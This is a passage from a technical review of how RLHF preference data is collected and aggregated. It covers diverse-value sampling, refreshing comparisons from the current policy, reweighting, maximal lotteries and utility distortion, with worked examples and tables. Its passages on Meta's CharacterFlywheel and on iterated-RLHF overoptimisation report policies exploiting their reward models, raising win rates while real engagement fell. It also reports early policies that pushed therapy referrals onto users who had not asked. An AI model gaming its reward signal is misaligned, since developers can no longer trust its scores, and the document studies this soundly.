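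Even the DPO results do not show that a different pool changes the reward learned from unlimited data. A single judge labelled every comparison by one value at a time, so there was no disagreement to combine. When the judge saw no difference between the best replies, the researchers picked one arbitrarily, which probably happened often with independent samples. More prompts might have produced enough informative pairs to make up for this, but the experiment did not vary the amount of data.

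### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, a person chooses one of four replies, all written by Llama-3.3-70B. In the first turn of a conversation, three replies come from the diverse-values prompt and the fourth is the model's default, while in later turns all four come from that prompt.

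PRISM has 27,172 comparisons, and its median participant held six conversations. The median in Community Alignment is 26, so it has much more data about each person. In that dataset, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement about the same replies. Annotators also explained their choices in writing for 44% of comparisons.

The annotators were not a representative sample. They all needed some English to follow the instructions, and many had university degrees. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education. They also instructed the model that wrote the shared prompts to avoid politics, mental health and human rights, topics on which people might disagree most. Annotators could still raise these topics in their own prompts, and the instructions encouraged them to talk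 about something that mattered to them.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), which uses both datasets, points out another difference. PRISM participants scored each reply from 1 to 100, whereas Community Alignment records only the favourite, so nobody can tell how a person ranked the other three. Recording only the favourite can also cause vote splitting, as with the lists of replies about Oppenheimer. Writing the replies together should reduce near-duplicates, but in the first turn the default may closely resemble one of the other three.

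Other researchers have started to use Community Alignment to study differing preferences. *MixDPO* (2026), which adapts DPO to preferences of varying strength, tests its method on Community Alignment and PRISM, with HH-RLHF as a more uniform control. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, found more moral and interpersonal content in Community Alignment than in HH-RLHF, which is mostly about facts.

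### Whose values, and whose idea of them

Zhang and colleagues chose the two dimensions based on an earlier study, in which about 200 people in each country wrote their own preferred replies to some prompts. People differed most on these two dimensions. The selection of replies favoured finding differences more than the choice of dimensions did. For each prompt, the researchers generated replies along four dimensions and chose which dimension to use by looking for the most clearly distinct replies. The survey therefore shows that people differ when offered a clear contrast, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would miss one in ordinary use.

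This evidence is enough for the negative claim, because a pool that misses even one major difference in values is missing something important. The positive claim, that negatively correlated sampling solves the problem, needs more support because Zhang and colleagues measured success only on the same two dimensions, as they acknowledge. Telling a model to represent "diverse values" also leaves the choice of values to the model.

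In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested the method on school mathematics problems and essay feedback, with newer models and human-written material for comparison. They asked for 20 items at once that reflected diverse instructional values. By one measure, this worked well on the mathematics problems. The average similarity between the embeddings of two problems fell from 0.65 to 0.40 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.54 to 0.34 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The average for human-written problems was 0.35.

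But the kinds of problem changed much less. Under direct prompting, 81% of the models' problems asked students simply to compute something. Negatively correlated sampling and a similar prompting method together brought this down to 64%, still well above the 49% among human-written problems. Problems that asked students to analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations stayed almost as rare. For essay feedback, negatively correlated sampling made almost no difference to how similar the comments were from Llama-3.3-70B, the model that wrote all of Community Alignment's replies. These results come from teaching materials rather than replies to a grieving user, but they show that embeddings can spread out a great deal while the underlying choices change much less.

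Replies that do express a different value may still be caricatures. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites evidence that models standing in for survey respondents can flatten or misrepresent identity groups, and a model asked for a religious reply could do the same. Some of the sampled replies are heavy-handed. One of Llama's replies to the procrastinating user begins "As someone who values productivity, I have to ask". The instructions for Community Alignment later ruled out such openings. When the researchers steered a model towards secular-rational values and asked it about organic food, it described itself as "a critical thinker". A judge looking for secular values may reward this description, although a secular user may find it irritating.

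People in the survey did choose the traditional and survival-oriented replies, which is somewhat reassuring. But Llama wrote all of those replies and the researchers selected them by hand, so the survey cannot show whether religious participants would have preferred replies written by people who share their faith.

Movva and colleagues found one way that forced variety can mislead a reward model. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower, after adjusting for length. The examples suggest that these replies lost because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since the annotators were mostly in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn that people dislike the subject, and then penalise replies that discuss it even when a user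 asks about it. The same could happen to religion if the prompt often adds it to replies about travel or public speaking.

### A new candidate changes the vote on the old ones

Suppose the pool for the grieving user contains secular replies, religious replies, and mixed replies that offer general comfort and mention faith as a possible source of support. Raters rank the three kinds as follows.

| Share of raters | Ranking, best to worst |
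|---|---|
| 55% | secular, mixed, religious |
| 25% | mixed, religious, secular |
| 20% | religious, mixed, secular |

Raters prefer the secular reply to each of the others by 55% to 45%, and they prefer the mixed reply to the religious one by 80% to 20%. A reply's Borda score is its average win rate against replies drawn from the pool. If 4% of the pool is religious and the other two kinds have equal shares, the secular reply scores 52.6% and the mixed reply 48.8%. If each kind makes up a third, the mixed reply scores 58.3% and the secular reply 53.3%, because the mixed reply wins more often against religious replies. The mixed reply scores higher than the secular one once religious replies exceed a sixth of the pool, provided the other two kinds have equal shares.

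A developer who adds religious replies to learn who wants them therefore also changes the order of the other two. Many people would welcome this, since nobody ranks the mixed reply last, but the developer may not have intended it. The religious reply still has the lowest score, 38.3%. With a single reward for everyone, its supporters would get the mixed reply at best. The new comparisons help them get religious replies only if the developer learns different rewards for different users or changes how the votes are combined.

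Each view's share of the pool depends on how the responses are generated, not on the raters. With independent sampling, the share reflects how often the model expresses that view. When prompted for diverse values, the model tends to give one response per view, whether half the population holds that view or a twentieth.

However, a developer can correct the shares afterwards without collecting new ratings. If the data include enough comparisons between each pair of reply types, the developer can reweight those comparisons in the loss so that religious replies count as 4% of the pool, or any other share. At 4%, the secular reply comes first again. Someone still has to sort the replies by type and choose the shares. If the data contain only secular replies, reweighting cannot reveal who would have preferred a religious one.

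## The view that comparisons should come from the current model

Even a pool of responses that covers every view at the start of training goes out of date. Training moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, and the policy soon writes responses unlike any that raters have compared. Developers usually respond by collecting on-policy data in repeated rounds and retraining the reward model each time, mostly to keep it accurate. When raters disagree, this can also change which response the reward model ranks first.

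### Why old comparisons stop helping

A style of answer that makes up 1% of the original model's output appears in about 2% of pairs sampled independently from that model. If training raises that style to half of the policy's output, half of the answers the reward model scores will be in a style that appeared in very few of its training comparisons. Its scores for those answers will be less precise, so even people who believe in a single underlying reward can favour collecting new comparisons from the current model.

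Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they blamed on a lack of data in that range. Some early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. For the harmlessness data, raters had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the data showed what to avoid but little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. The policy's harmlessness scores had also risen to the upper end of the range in the comparison data.

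Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the stronger argument that a reward network of limited size cannot match raters' preferences everywhere, so the scores that best fit the original model's responses generally differ from those that best fit the current model's. Even unlimited ratings of the original model's responses would not correct this difference. This is the misspecified case, in which the guarantee from Ge and colleagues no longer holds.

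### Early rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Bai and colleagues called their remedy iterated online RLHF. They trained the best policy they could, asked crowdworkers to compare its responses, mixed these comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the combined data. The final reward model correctly predicted the raters' choices in 74% of held-out comparisons from the base data, 70% of those from best-of-N sampling and 67% of those from the online policies. Bai and colleagues took the decline as a sign that good responses are harder to tell apart.

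Their first online policy had more data and better settings than the earlier one, so they ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter models. One was trained on about 44,000 comparisons from the base data, and the other on the same total, with about 15,000 each from the base data, best-of-N sampling and the online policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

This is good evidence that newer comparisons help, because people judged the results and the datasets were equal in size. It doesn't show that developers should use only new comparisons, since a third of the better dataset was old. That dataset was also more varied than the base data, which may itself have helped.

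Meta's researchers worked on a larger scale for *Llama 2* (2023), collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and training five successive RLHF versions. Before each new version, they gathered comparisons of the latest models' responses because they expected the reward model's accuracy to drop quickly otherwise. They also kept public datasets of other models' responses because they had seen no harm from doing so.

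From the third version onwards, Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2's answers above ChatGPT's more than half the time, on both helpfulness and safety. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version won more than 60% of the time. But in human raters' helpfulness comparisons, the largest model won only 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and lost about a third. The versions did improve, but each also had more data than the last, so these results don't show whether the improvement came from using fresh comparisons or from having more of them.

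### How quickly a reward model ages

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how they developed 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They retrained the reward model as new comparisons arrived. The table shows how often each version of the reward model agreed with annotators on four batches of comparisons from late 2024.

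| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A month-old reward model did little better than guessing on the next batch, and training on that batch restored its accuracy. When annotators chatted with the characters live instead of judging stored conversations, older reward models scored between 50% and 55% on later batches. However, the policy, the product and its users' conversations were all changing, so these figures do not show how much of the decline the policy caused.

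Nie and colleagues also found that training the policy on prompts from the latest model's conversations raised their measure of engagement depth by 10.6% relative to prompts from earlier versions. This supports keeping the training material recent, but they varied the conversations the policy had to continue, not the responses raters compared.

Regular refreshing did not stop the policy from exploiting the reward model. The twelfth version beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time according to a reward model trained on user traffic, yet engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

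Collecting new judgements throughout training is expensive. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a cheaper method, in which developers generate one batch of responses from the current model before training starts or resumes, then mix it with existing comparisons of other models' responses.

### Whether a model learns more from its own responses

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, tested on-policy and off-policy data in every order over two rounds of DPO. The on-policy pairs came from the model in training, and the off-policy pairs were UltraFeedback's existing responses, which came from many models. The same automatic judge labelled both. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with reference answers.

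| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | about 22% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | about 19% |

Llama-3, which had already been trained extensively, always gained more from its own responses. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, did best with other models' responses first and its own afterwards. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied responses early and high-quality ones later. A third model, Phi-2, did better with off-policy data in every setting, but its win rate stayed between 4% and 6.5%, so we can conclude little from it.

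Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *InCo-DPO*. A lightly trained Mistral model learned more from the responses of Qwen2.5-72B, a far stronger model, than from its own, while Llama-3 and Gemma-2 learned more from their own. Wang and colleagues then had the stronger model write the first two to eight tokens of each response and the model being trained write the rest. These mixed responses worked better than responses from either model alone. The two studies' agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback prompts, and both lightly trained models came from the same 2023 project.

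*CroCo* (2026), a study of training across languages, reports a result more favourable to on-policy data. EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points over the baseline, and often nothing, when trained on responses from the smaller aya-3B. When trained on its own responses, it improved in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the gap to the source of the responses rather than their quality, but using a smaller model's responses may well have changed both.

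Together, the results suggest that a model with little previous training benefits from better models' responses, and that its own responses become more useful as it improves. They are weaker evidence about how to collect human comparisons, because a single automatic judge labelled every response in the experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. There were no disagreements between raters, so the choice of pool could not affect how such disagreements were resolved.

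### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues want the benefit of fresh comparisons without paying for them. Their method gives each old comparison of y and y′ the weight

[π(y) · π(y′)] / [π₀(y) · π₀(y′)],

where π₀ is the model that wrote the responses and π is the current policy. Pairs that the current policy would often produce then count for more. With enough data, the refitted reward approaches the one that fresh pairs would give.

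The main experiments used a large reward model in place of human raters. On a summarisation task, a one-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary RLHF and 73.6% after three stages with reweighting, averaged over three runs. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels instead, the win rate also rose, from 57.0% to 70.4%.

The reweighting itself may account for only a small part of the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous stage's policy instead of from the original model. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. To keep the results stable, they also raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.014. Weights for whole responses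 can be far more extreme than that, but the correction was still mild.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a related approach that adapts the reward model to the policy's current responses throughout training, and reports faster learning.

### One update can change the winner

In the earlier example of raters judging A, B and C, B is the Condorcet winner, but A gets a higher reward than B whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. If the original model produces all three equally often, the fitted rewards are 0.92 for A, 0.78 for B and 0 for C.

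When β is 1, the ideal policy multiplies the three probabilities by the exponentials of these rewards, which are 2.51, 2.18 and 1. C's new probability is 1 divided by the sum of these exponentials, so it falls from 33% to about 18%.

If the developer now draws new pairs from this policy and refits the reward, B comes first with 0.89 to A's 0.87, because C is below the threshold. The raters' preferences have not changed. The next table continues the process, with each update starting from the latest policy.

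| Updates so far | A's share | B's share | C's share | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 44% | 38% | 18% | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 49% | 43% | 8% | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 48% | 48% | 4% | 0.76 | 0.93 |

After the fourth update, the policy produces B 53% of the time and A 45%. Stronger training makes the change more abrupt. If β is 10 and the developer trains each policy from the original model, the first policy produces A about four times as often as B, and the second produces B about seven times as often as A. Users could see the policy's more common answer change between two releases for no reason that any rater would recognise.

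Applying full importance weights to the comparisons from the even pool would have the same effect without any new ratings. Each A–B comparison would count about 1.5 times, each A–C comparison 0.7 times and each B–C comparison 0.6 times, and the refitted model would rank B first. So the reversal comes from the change in opponents, whether the developer collects new comparisons or reweights the old ones.

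Checking the refitted reward model on old data would not reveal a problem. On pairs of different responses from the even pool, the original reward model agrees with a random rater 61.7% of the time and the refitted one 65%. The newer reward models in Nie and colleagues' table also kept their accuracy on older batches, which is evidence against forgetting but does not rule out reversals of this kind.

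### Why the majority's choice need not win

Refreshing the comparisons tends to help a Condorcet winner. Borda scores average exactly one half over the pool, because every win for one response is a loss for another. A Condorcet winner beats each rival more often than not, so its score is above that average in any pool that contains a rival. If the reward were the Borda score itself and each update took a small step from the latest policy, the winner's share would grow in every round.

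Actual training can differ from this in important ways. Suppose β is 0.5 and every round restarts from the original model. C's share levels off at about 25%, and A stays first however many times the developer refreshes the pool. If β is 1 instead, C levels off at just under 18%, and B stays first. The strength of the KL penalty therefore determines which answer ranks first, although developers usually set it for other reasons.

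Training can also nearly eliminate the majority's choice before later updates can favor it. Suppose the original model produces B only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and C. With β at 10, one update leaves A about 1,600 times as common as B. With unlimited comparisons, B would still overtake A after four more updates. But 10,000 pairs from the new policy would include only about 13 that compare B with another response, too few to tell a 55% preference from a 45% one.

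Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. In the population that Procaccia and colleagues constructed for "Describe Paris", raters prefer romance to art, art to food and food to romance. When nearly all the descriptions are about romance, food ranks first. If food then dominates the descriptions, art ranks first, and if art dominates, romance does. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons from the current model can therefore keep the policy cycling among the three. This is one motive for Nash methods, which look for a stable mixture instead.

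### A narrower policy makes a narrower pool

When the current model writes all the candidates, any kind of response that training suppresses also disappears from the next round of comparisons. This can happen within a single update. In the example of the grieving user, when 4% of replies are religious and the rest are split evenly between secular and mixed, religious replies get the lowest reward. One update with β at 1 halves their share to about 2%. With β at 10, their share falls to roughly 2 in 100,000, and a batch of 10,000 pairs would probably contain none.

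This matters if the developer later wants to learn separate rewards for different users or check whether opinions have changed, since the responses in the old comparisons may no longer resemble what the model writes. Prompting the model to express diverse values in each round would help, but the candidates would no longer be a plain sample of its output.

Bai and colleagues worried about this in 2022, because RLHF tends to make a model's output less varied. They partly addressed it by collecting comparisons from several snapshots of the policy at once, including some from earlier rounds.

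Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) observed the loss of variety in a controlled simulation, reported in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A large reward model took the place of human raters, and small language models went through four rounds of comparison and training. When each round continued from the last policy, variety shrank and policies that had exploited the reward model were hard to repair. Restarting each round from the original model was more reliable, but it limited how far the policy could improve.

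### Keeping older responses in the pool

Keeping the old comparisons is the simplest protection. Wolf and colleagues found that training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Most of the advantage seems to come from having more data, because when they kept the total fixed, sampling from every round worked only slightly better than using the latest round alone. Improvements became small after three rounds in most versions of the experiment.

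*Llama 2* gives a more specific reason to keep old data. Meta's researchers fine-tuned the third version of the model only on samples from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding back the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this. These samples were examples for the policy to imitate, not comparisons for the reward model, so this is only an argument by analogy for keeping old comparisons.

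Keeping old comparisons can only add information if a single reward underlies every label, but when raters disagree, it can also change which response ranks first and so whose preference prevails. In the A, B, C example, training on the latest round alone would have ranked B first. Training on equal numbers of comparisons from the even pool and from the first updated policy puts A back in front, with 0.88 to B's 0.84. The old comparisons lose this influence only gradually, as later rounds outnumber them.

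Another proposal is to compare every new response with a fixed set of references. If the developer ranks responses by their win rates against that set, changes in the policy cannot reverse the order of two responses. If the set contained equal shares of A, B and C, A would come first in every round. But the ranking still depends on which references someone chooses. If the set contained only A and B, B would come first.

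Fixed references also become less informative as the policy improves. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) reports an experiment that paired each response from the latest policy with one from the original model. The policy's win rate against the original reached 86% in one round and 89% in the next, but its responses scored little better. When one side nearly always wins, the comparisons reveal little about which of the policy's own responses is best. Drawing both responses from the latest policy led to a substantially higher average reward.

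For Llama 2, Meta's researchers compromised by sampling from both the new model and the previous one in each round of annotation. This gave raters more varied responses and let the researchers compare the two models without extra annotation. With a mixture, the developer still has to decide how much each model's responses should count. If the developer records which model wrote each response, they can refit the reward model with the rounds weighted differently and see which rankings change.

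## The view that the aggregation rule should be replaced

Refitting a reward model with different weights shows which rankings depend on the pool, but not which weights are right. With the A, B and C raters, the winner depends on C's share of the pool, and nothing in the raters' choices determines what that share should be. Some researchers conclude that no choice of pool can solve this, because a rule that scores each response against the pool always lets the sampling settings influence the winner. They propose changing the rule, either by comparing whole policies against each other without any scores or by averaging scores across types of rater.

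### A game between two policies

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the share of raters who prefer the first. A preference model can represent a majority cycle, which a single score per response cannot. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this inability the decisive disadvantage of score-based models.

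Training then becomes a game. Two policies each write a response to the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a random rater prefers its response:

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ_y Σ_z π(y) · π′(z) · P(y ≻ z).

The aim is to find the policy with the highest worst-case win rate across all opponents. One player's gain is the other's loss and both have the same options, so the highest win rate a policy can guarantee is one half. When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

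*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that, without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin, where the margin of y over z is P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y). According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), linear programming can find a maximal lottery efficiently, and almost every set of preferences has only one.

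With the A, B and C raters, B has a margin of 0.10 over A and 0.20 over C. A policy that writes A with probability a and C with probability c therefore loses to one that always writes B by 0.10a + 0.20c on average, so the maximal lottery gives B all the probability. This result does not depend on C's share of the pool.

In a cycle, no option beats every other. In an example from *Jackpot!*, Ana ranks three colours red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Each colour beats one of the others by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so the lottery gives each a probability of one third. The colours also have equal Borda scores, but a trained reward model would probably score one slightly higher by chance, and the policy would then favour it.

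If the margins in a three-way cycle differ, the lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the "Describe Paris" population, romance beats art by 0.28, art beats food by 0.28 and food beats romance by 0.10, so the lottery gives romance 42%, food 42% and art 15%. It ties on average with a policy that always writes about romance, because it gains 0.42 × 0.10 from food and loses the same amount, 0.15 × 0.28, from art.

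### What stops depending on the pool

A sufficiently flexible preference model, unlike a set of scores, can fit every pair even when raters disagree. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns the same win probabilities from any pool in which every pair sometimes appears.

Adding an exact duplicate does no harm either. A second copy of the food description would split food's 42% with the original and leave the probabilities of romance and art unchanged, whereas under the Borda count the same copy moved first place from romance to art. Removing a response that has zero probability in the lottery also leaves the other probabilities unchanged.

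When majority preferences form a cycle, removing a response to which the rule gives some probability can still change the balance between the others. Without food, romance beats art and gets all the probability, although art had 15% before.

### Why near-duplicates can still change the result

Halpern and colleagues warn that approximate clones can alter a maximal lottery no matter how close they are to the original. A tiny change in preferences can flip the result when two answers are nearly tied. Suppose 50.1% of raters prefer answer P to answer Q, so the lottery always chooses P. Someone then adds a slightly better wording of Q, which 50.1% prefer to P and 50.2% prefer to the old wording. The new wording beats both other answers, so users now always get Q's message instead of P, because of a change that affected about one rater in 500.

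A smaller rewording can do this when P and Q are closer to a tie, so no single standard for how close a copy must be can rule it out for every pool. If the contests are not nearly tied and the original lottery is unique, a close enough copy hardly changes the total probability of each kind of answer, though it may take all the probability of the response it copies.

*Independence of Approximate Clones* uses near-ties to prove that no voting rule that follows the majority between two candidates can guarantee that when a winner drops out, its near-clone wins. Suppose 50 voters rank a, b, c, another 50 rank c, b, a, and one ranks a, c, b. All but one of them rank a and b next to each other, so the two are near-clones, and a beats each rival by 51 to 50. If a drops out, b should win, but c beats b by 51 to 50. Maximal lotteries also follow the majority between two candidates, so they fail too.

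The failure may be less common in practice. The same study found that in Scottish local elections, figure skating results and small groups' rankings of AI-written statements, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one of them changed the outcome. But it tested other voting rules, not maximal lotteries.

Changing who the raters are can have a similar effect. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows that a small shift in the mix of groups can change the lottery's probabilities even when every majority stays the same. If food's share against romance rose from 55% to 60% in the Paris example, art's probability would rise from 15% to 26%, although nobody had changed their mind about art. The paper proposes choosing a lottery that does well under the worst plausible mix of groups.

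### The starting model comes back in

Developers normally add a KL penalty to the game so that neither policy strays far from the original model. The penalty gives the game a single equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains. It also makes the policies less sensitive to small differences between nearly tied responses. When β is 10, raising a response's win probability by 0.002 makes it only about 2% more common relative to its rivals.

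The penalty has a less welcome effect, which follows from the formula for the ideal policy. Against a fixed opponent, a response's win probability plays the part of its reward, so at equilibrium

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(β · P(y ≻ π)).

P(y ≻ π) is y's average win rate against responses from the trained policy. It is a Borda score with the policy as the pool.

Suppose the original model produces A, B and C equally often. With β at 10, the equilibrium policy produces B 54% of the time, A 39% and C 7%. With β at 1, it produces C 29% of the time, which is above the one-fifth threshold, and A slightly more often than B (35.9% to 35.1%). These figures depend on the original model but not on which comparisons raters see. The policy approaches the full independence of a maximal lottery only as the penalty weakens.

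### How much average utility a method can lose

The response a majority chooses may not have the highest average utility, so Gölz and colleagues measure how much average utility each method can lose. In their model, each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses by a Bradley–Terry model whose score gap is η times the utility gap. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers, so a distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average.

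| Method | Independent pairs, no KL limit | Independent pairs, KL limit | Correlated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count, standard RLHF | between about η and order η² | grows at least exponentially in η | no bound |
| Maximal lottery, Nash learning | about η/2 | about η/2 | about η/2 |

These rates apply when η is large. If raters choose the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, η is 4.6. The exact bound for maximal lotteries is then 2.34. Without a KL limit, the upper bound for Borda is the square of that, about 5.5.

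The proof for maximal lotteries compares the logistic curve with straight lines. Write U for average utility and ℓ for (σ(η) − ½)/η. For any two policies,

P(π ≻ π′) − ½ ≤ η · [U(π)/4 − ℓ · U(π′)].

A maximal lottery wins at least half its contests against the policy with the highest average utility. Putting those two policies into the inequality makes the left side at least zero, so the ratio of their utilities is at most 1/(4ℓ). A Borda winner has no such guarantee, so the proof has to compare both it and the best response with the pool, which weakens the bound by the same factor twice.

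No method can beat the lottery's bound on every population if each rater makes only one comparison. Suppose 19% of raters assign a utility of 1 to response a and 0 to every other response, while the remaining 81% assign 0 to a and 0.1 to the others. With η at 4.6, raters split evenly on every pair. The average utility is 0.19 for a and 0.08 for each of the others, but the data don't show which response has the higher average.

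The exponential result for standard RLHF depends on a mismatch between the pool and the starting model. The pool consists almost entirely of a response c that the starting model hardly ever writes. The KL limit keeps c rare, so the policy must in effect choose between a and b, whose rewards come almost entirely from their comparisons with c.

With η at 10, about one rater in 2,200 assigns a utility of 1 to b and 0 to both a and c. The rest assign 1 to c, 0.1 to a and 0 to b. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b gets the higher reward because it loses slightly less often. Yet 73% of raters prefer a to b, and a's average utility is about 220 times as high as b's.

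This is a reason for caution about using responses from other models, but the case is extreme. With η at 10, a rater picks the worst response over the best only once in 22,000 comparisons. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard RLHF can be when the candidates come from the starting model, as is common. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up, co-written by Haghtalab, whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

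### A chain of narrow wins

The unbounded case arises when raters mostly compare each response with its neighbours in a sequence. Gölz and colleagues build the sequence with three equally common types of rater, all of which give the first response a utility of one third. To make each next response, they find the type that likes the current one most, cut its utility to zero, and raise the utility of each of the other two types by slightly less than half of that loss.

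The new response wins the vote even though average utility falls. The logistic curve flattens as gaps widen, so one type's large loss removes fewer votes than two moderate gains add. With η at 5, the first five responses are as follows.

| Response | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average utility | Share preferring it to the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
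| a₂ | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| a₃ | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| a₄ | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |
| a₅ | 0 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.244 | 52.5% |

If raters see only neighbouring pairs, the Bradley–Terry model can match every win share exactly by giving each response a higher reward than the one before. The reward for a₅ is then 0.43 higher than the reward for a₁, so the model predicts that 61% of raters prefer a₅ to a₁, but only 41% do. In the proof, raters also see the other pairs occasionally, but too rarely to change the order of the rewards.

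As the sequence gets longer, average utility falls towards zero while the reward keeps rising. A policy that maximises the reward always produces the last response, so the best average utility can exceed the policy's by an arbitrarily large factor.

The maximal lottery over these five responses assigns probabilities of 32% to a₁, 56% to a₂ and 13% to a₃, for an average utility of 0.325. To compute it, a developer needs reliable win probabilities for the pairs that the neighbour-only design leaves out.

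Comparing each new model's responses only with the previous version's could produce this kind of chain. Gölz and colleagues raise a related concern about Chatbot Arena, which ranks models with a Bradley–Terry fit and shows new and highly ranked ones more often.

### Averaging rewards across types of rater

Shirali and colleagues would keep a single reward but define it as the average of the rater types' rewards. They argue for an average because a type's scores can be inferred from its choices only up to an added constant. Adding ten points to all of one type's scores doesn't affect its choices, and it raises every response's average equally, so the ranking stays the same. A rule that maximised the reward of the worst-off type could favour a different response after the same change.

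Ranking by the average can give a different result from majority vote as well as from Borda count. In one example, three equally common types of rater rate summaries by length.

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it beats each of the others with 50.3% of the votes. It comes first under Borda, and a maximal lottery would always choose it. Replacing the rule therefore means deciding whether a narrow majority or two groups' stronger preferences should count more.

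Averaging rewards across types of rater can also misrepresent how strongly each type cares. A Bradley–Terry model assigns wider reward gaps to raters who choose more consistently, so careful raters have more influence on the average than raters who care just as much but often click the wrong answer.

Procaccia and colleagues proved that, for Bradley–Terry raters, anonymous single comparisons are not enough to determine the average, because populations with different averages can produce identical win shares. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any continuous model of choice.

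### What two labels from one rater reveal

Two populations can both split evenly between y₁ and y₂ in different ways. In one, everyone is indifferent. In the other, half the raters choose y₁ 99% of the time and half choose y₂ 99% of the time. If a randomly chosen rater could judge the pair twice, independently, the probability of picking y₂ both times would be 25% in the first population and 49% in the second.

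Shirali and colleagues use this to improve DPO. Write Δ for the average reward gap and V for the variance of the gap across raters. They approximate the share who prefer y₂ as

σ(Δ) + ½ · σ″(Δ) · V,

where ordinary DPO uses σ(Δ) alone. To estimate V, let J be the probability that one rater picks y₂ twice and p the probability of picking it once. Then

V ≈ (J − p²) / σ′(Δ)².

J can be estimated without asking anyone the same question twice. A network trains on two different comparisons by the same person, learns to predict the two answers jointly, and then estimates J for the case where the same comparison is repeated. The developer only needs to know which labels came from the same rater, and datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment record this.

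The formulas are rough when raters' reward gaps differ widely. In the divided population from Procaccia and colleagues' proof, the gaps are 6.9 and −0.69, and their true variance is about 14. The formula gives a variance V of about 66, even with the correct average gap.

Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small simulation with 40 possible responses and three rater types. Ordinary DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. Increasing the correction beyond its theoretical strength brought the policy even closer to the ideal one.

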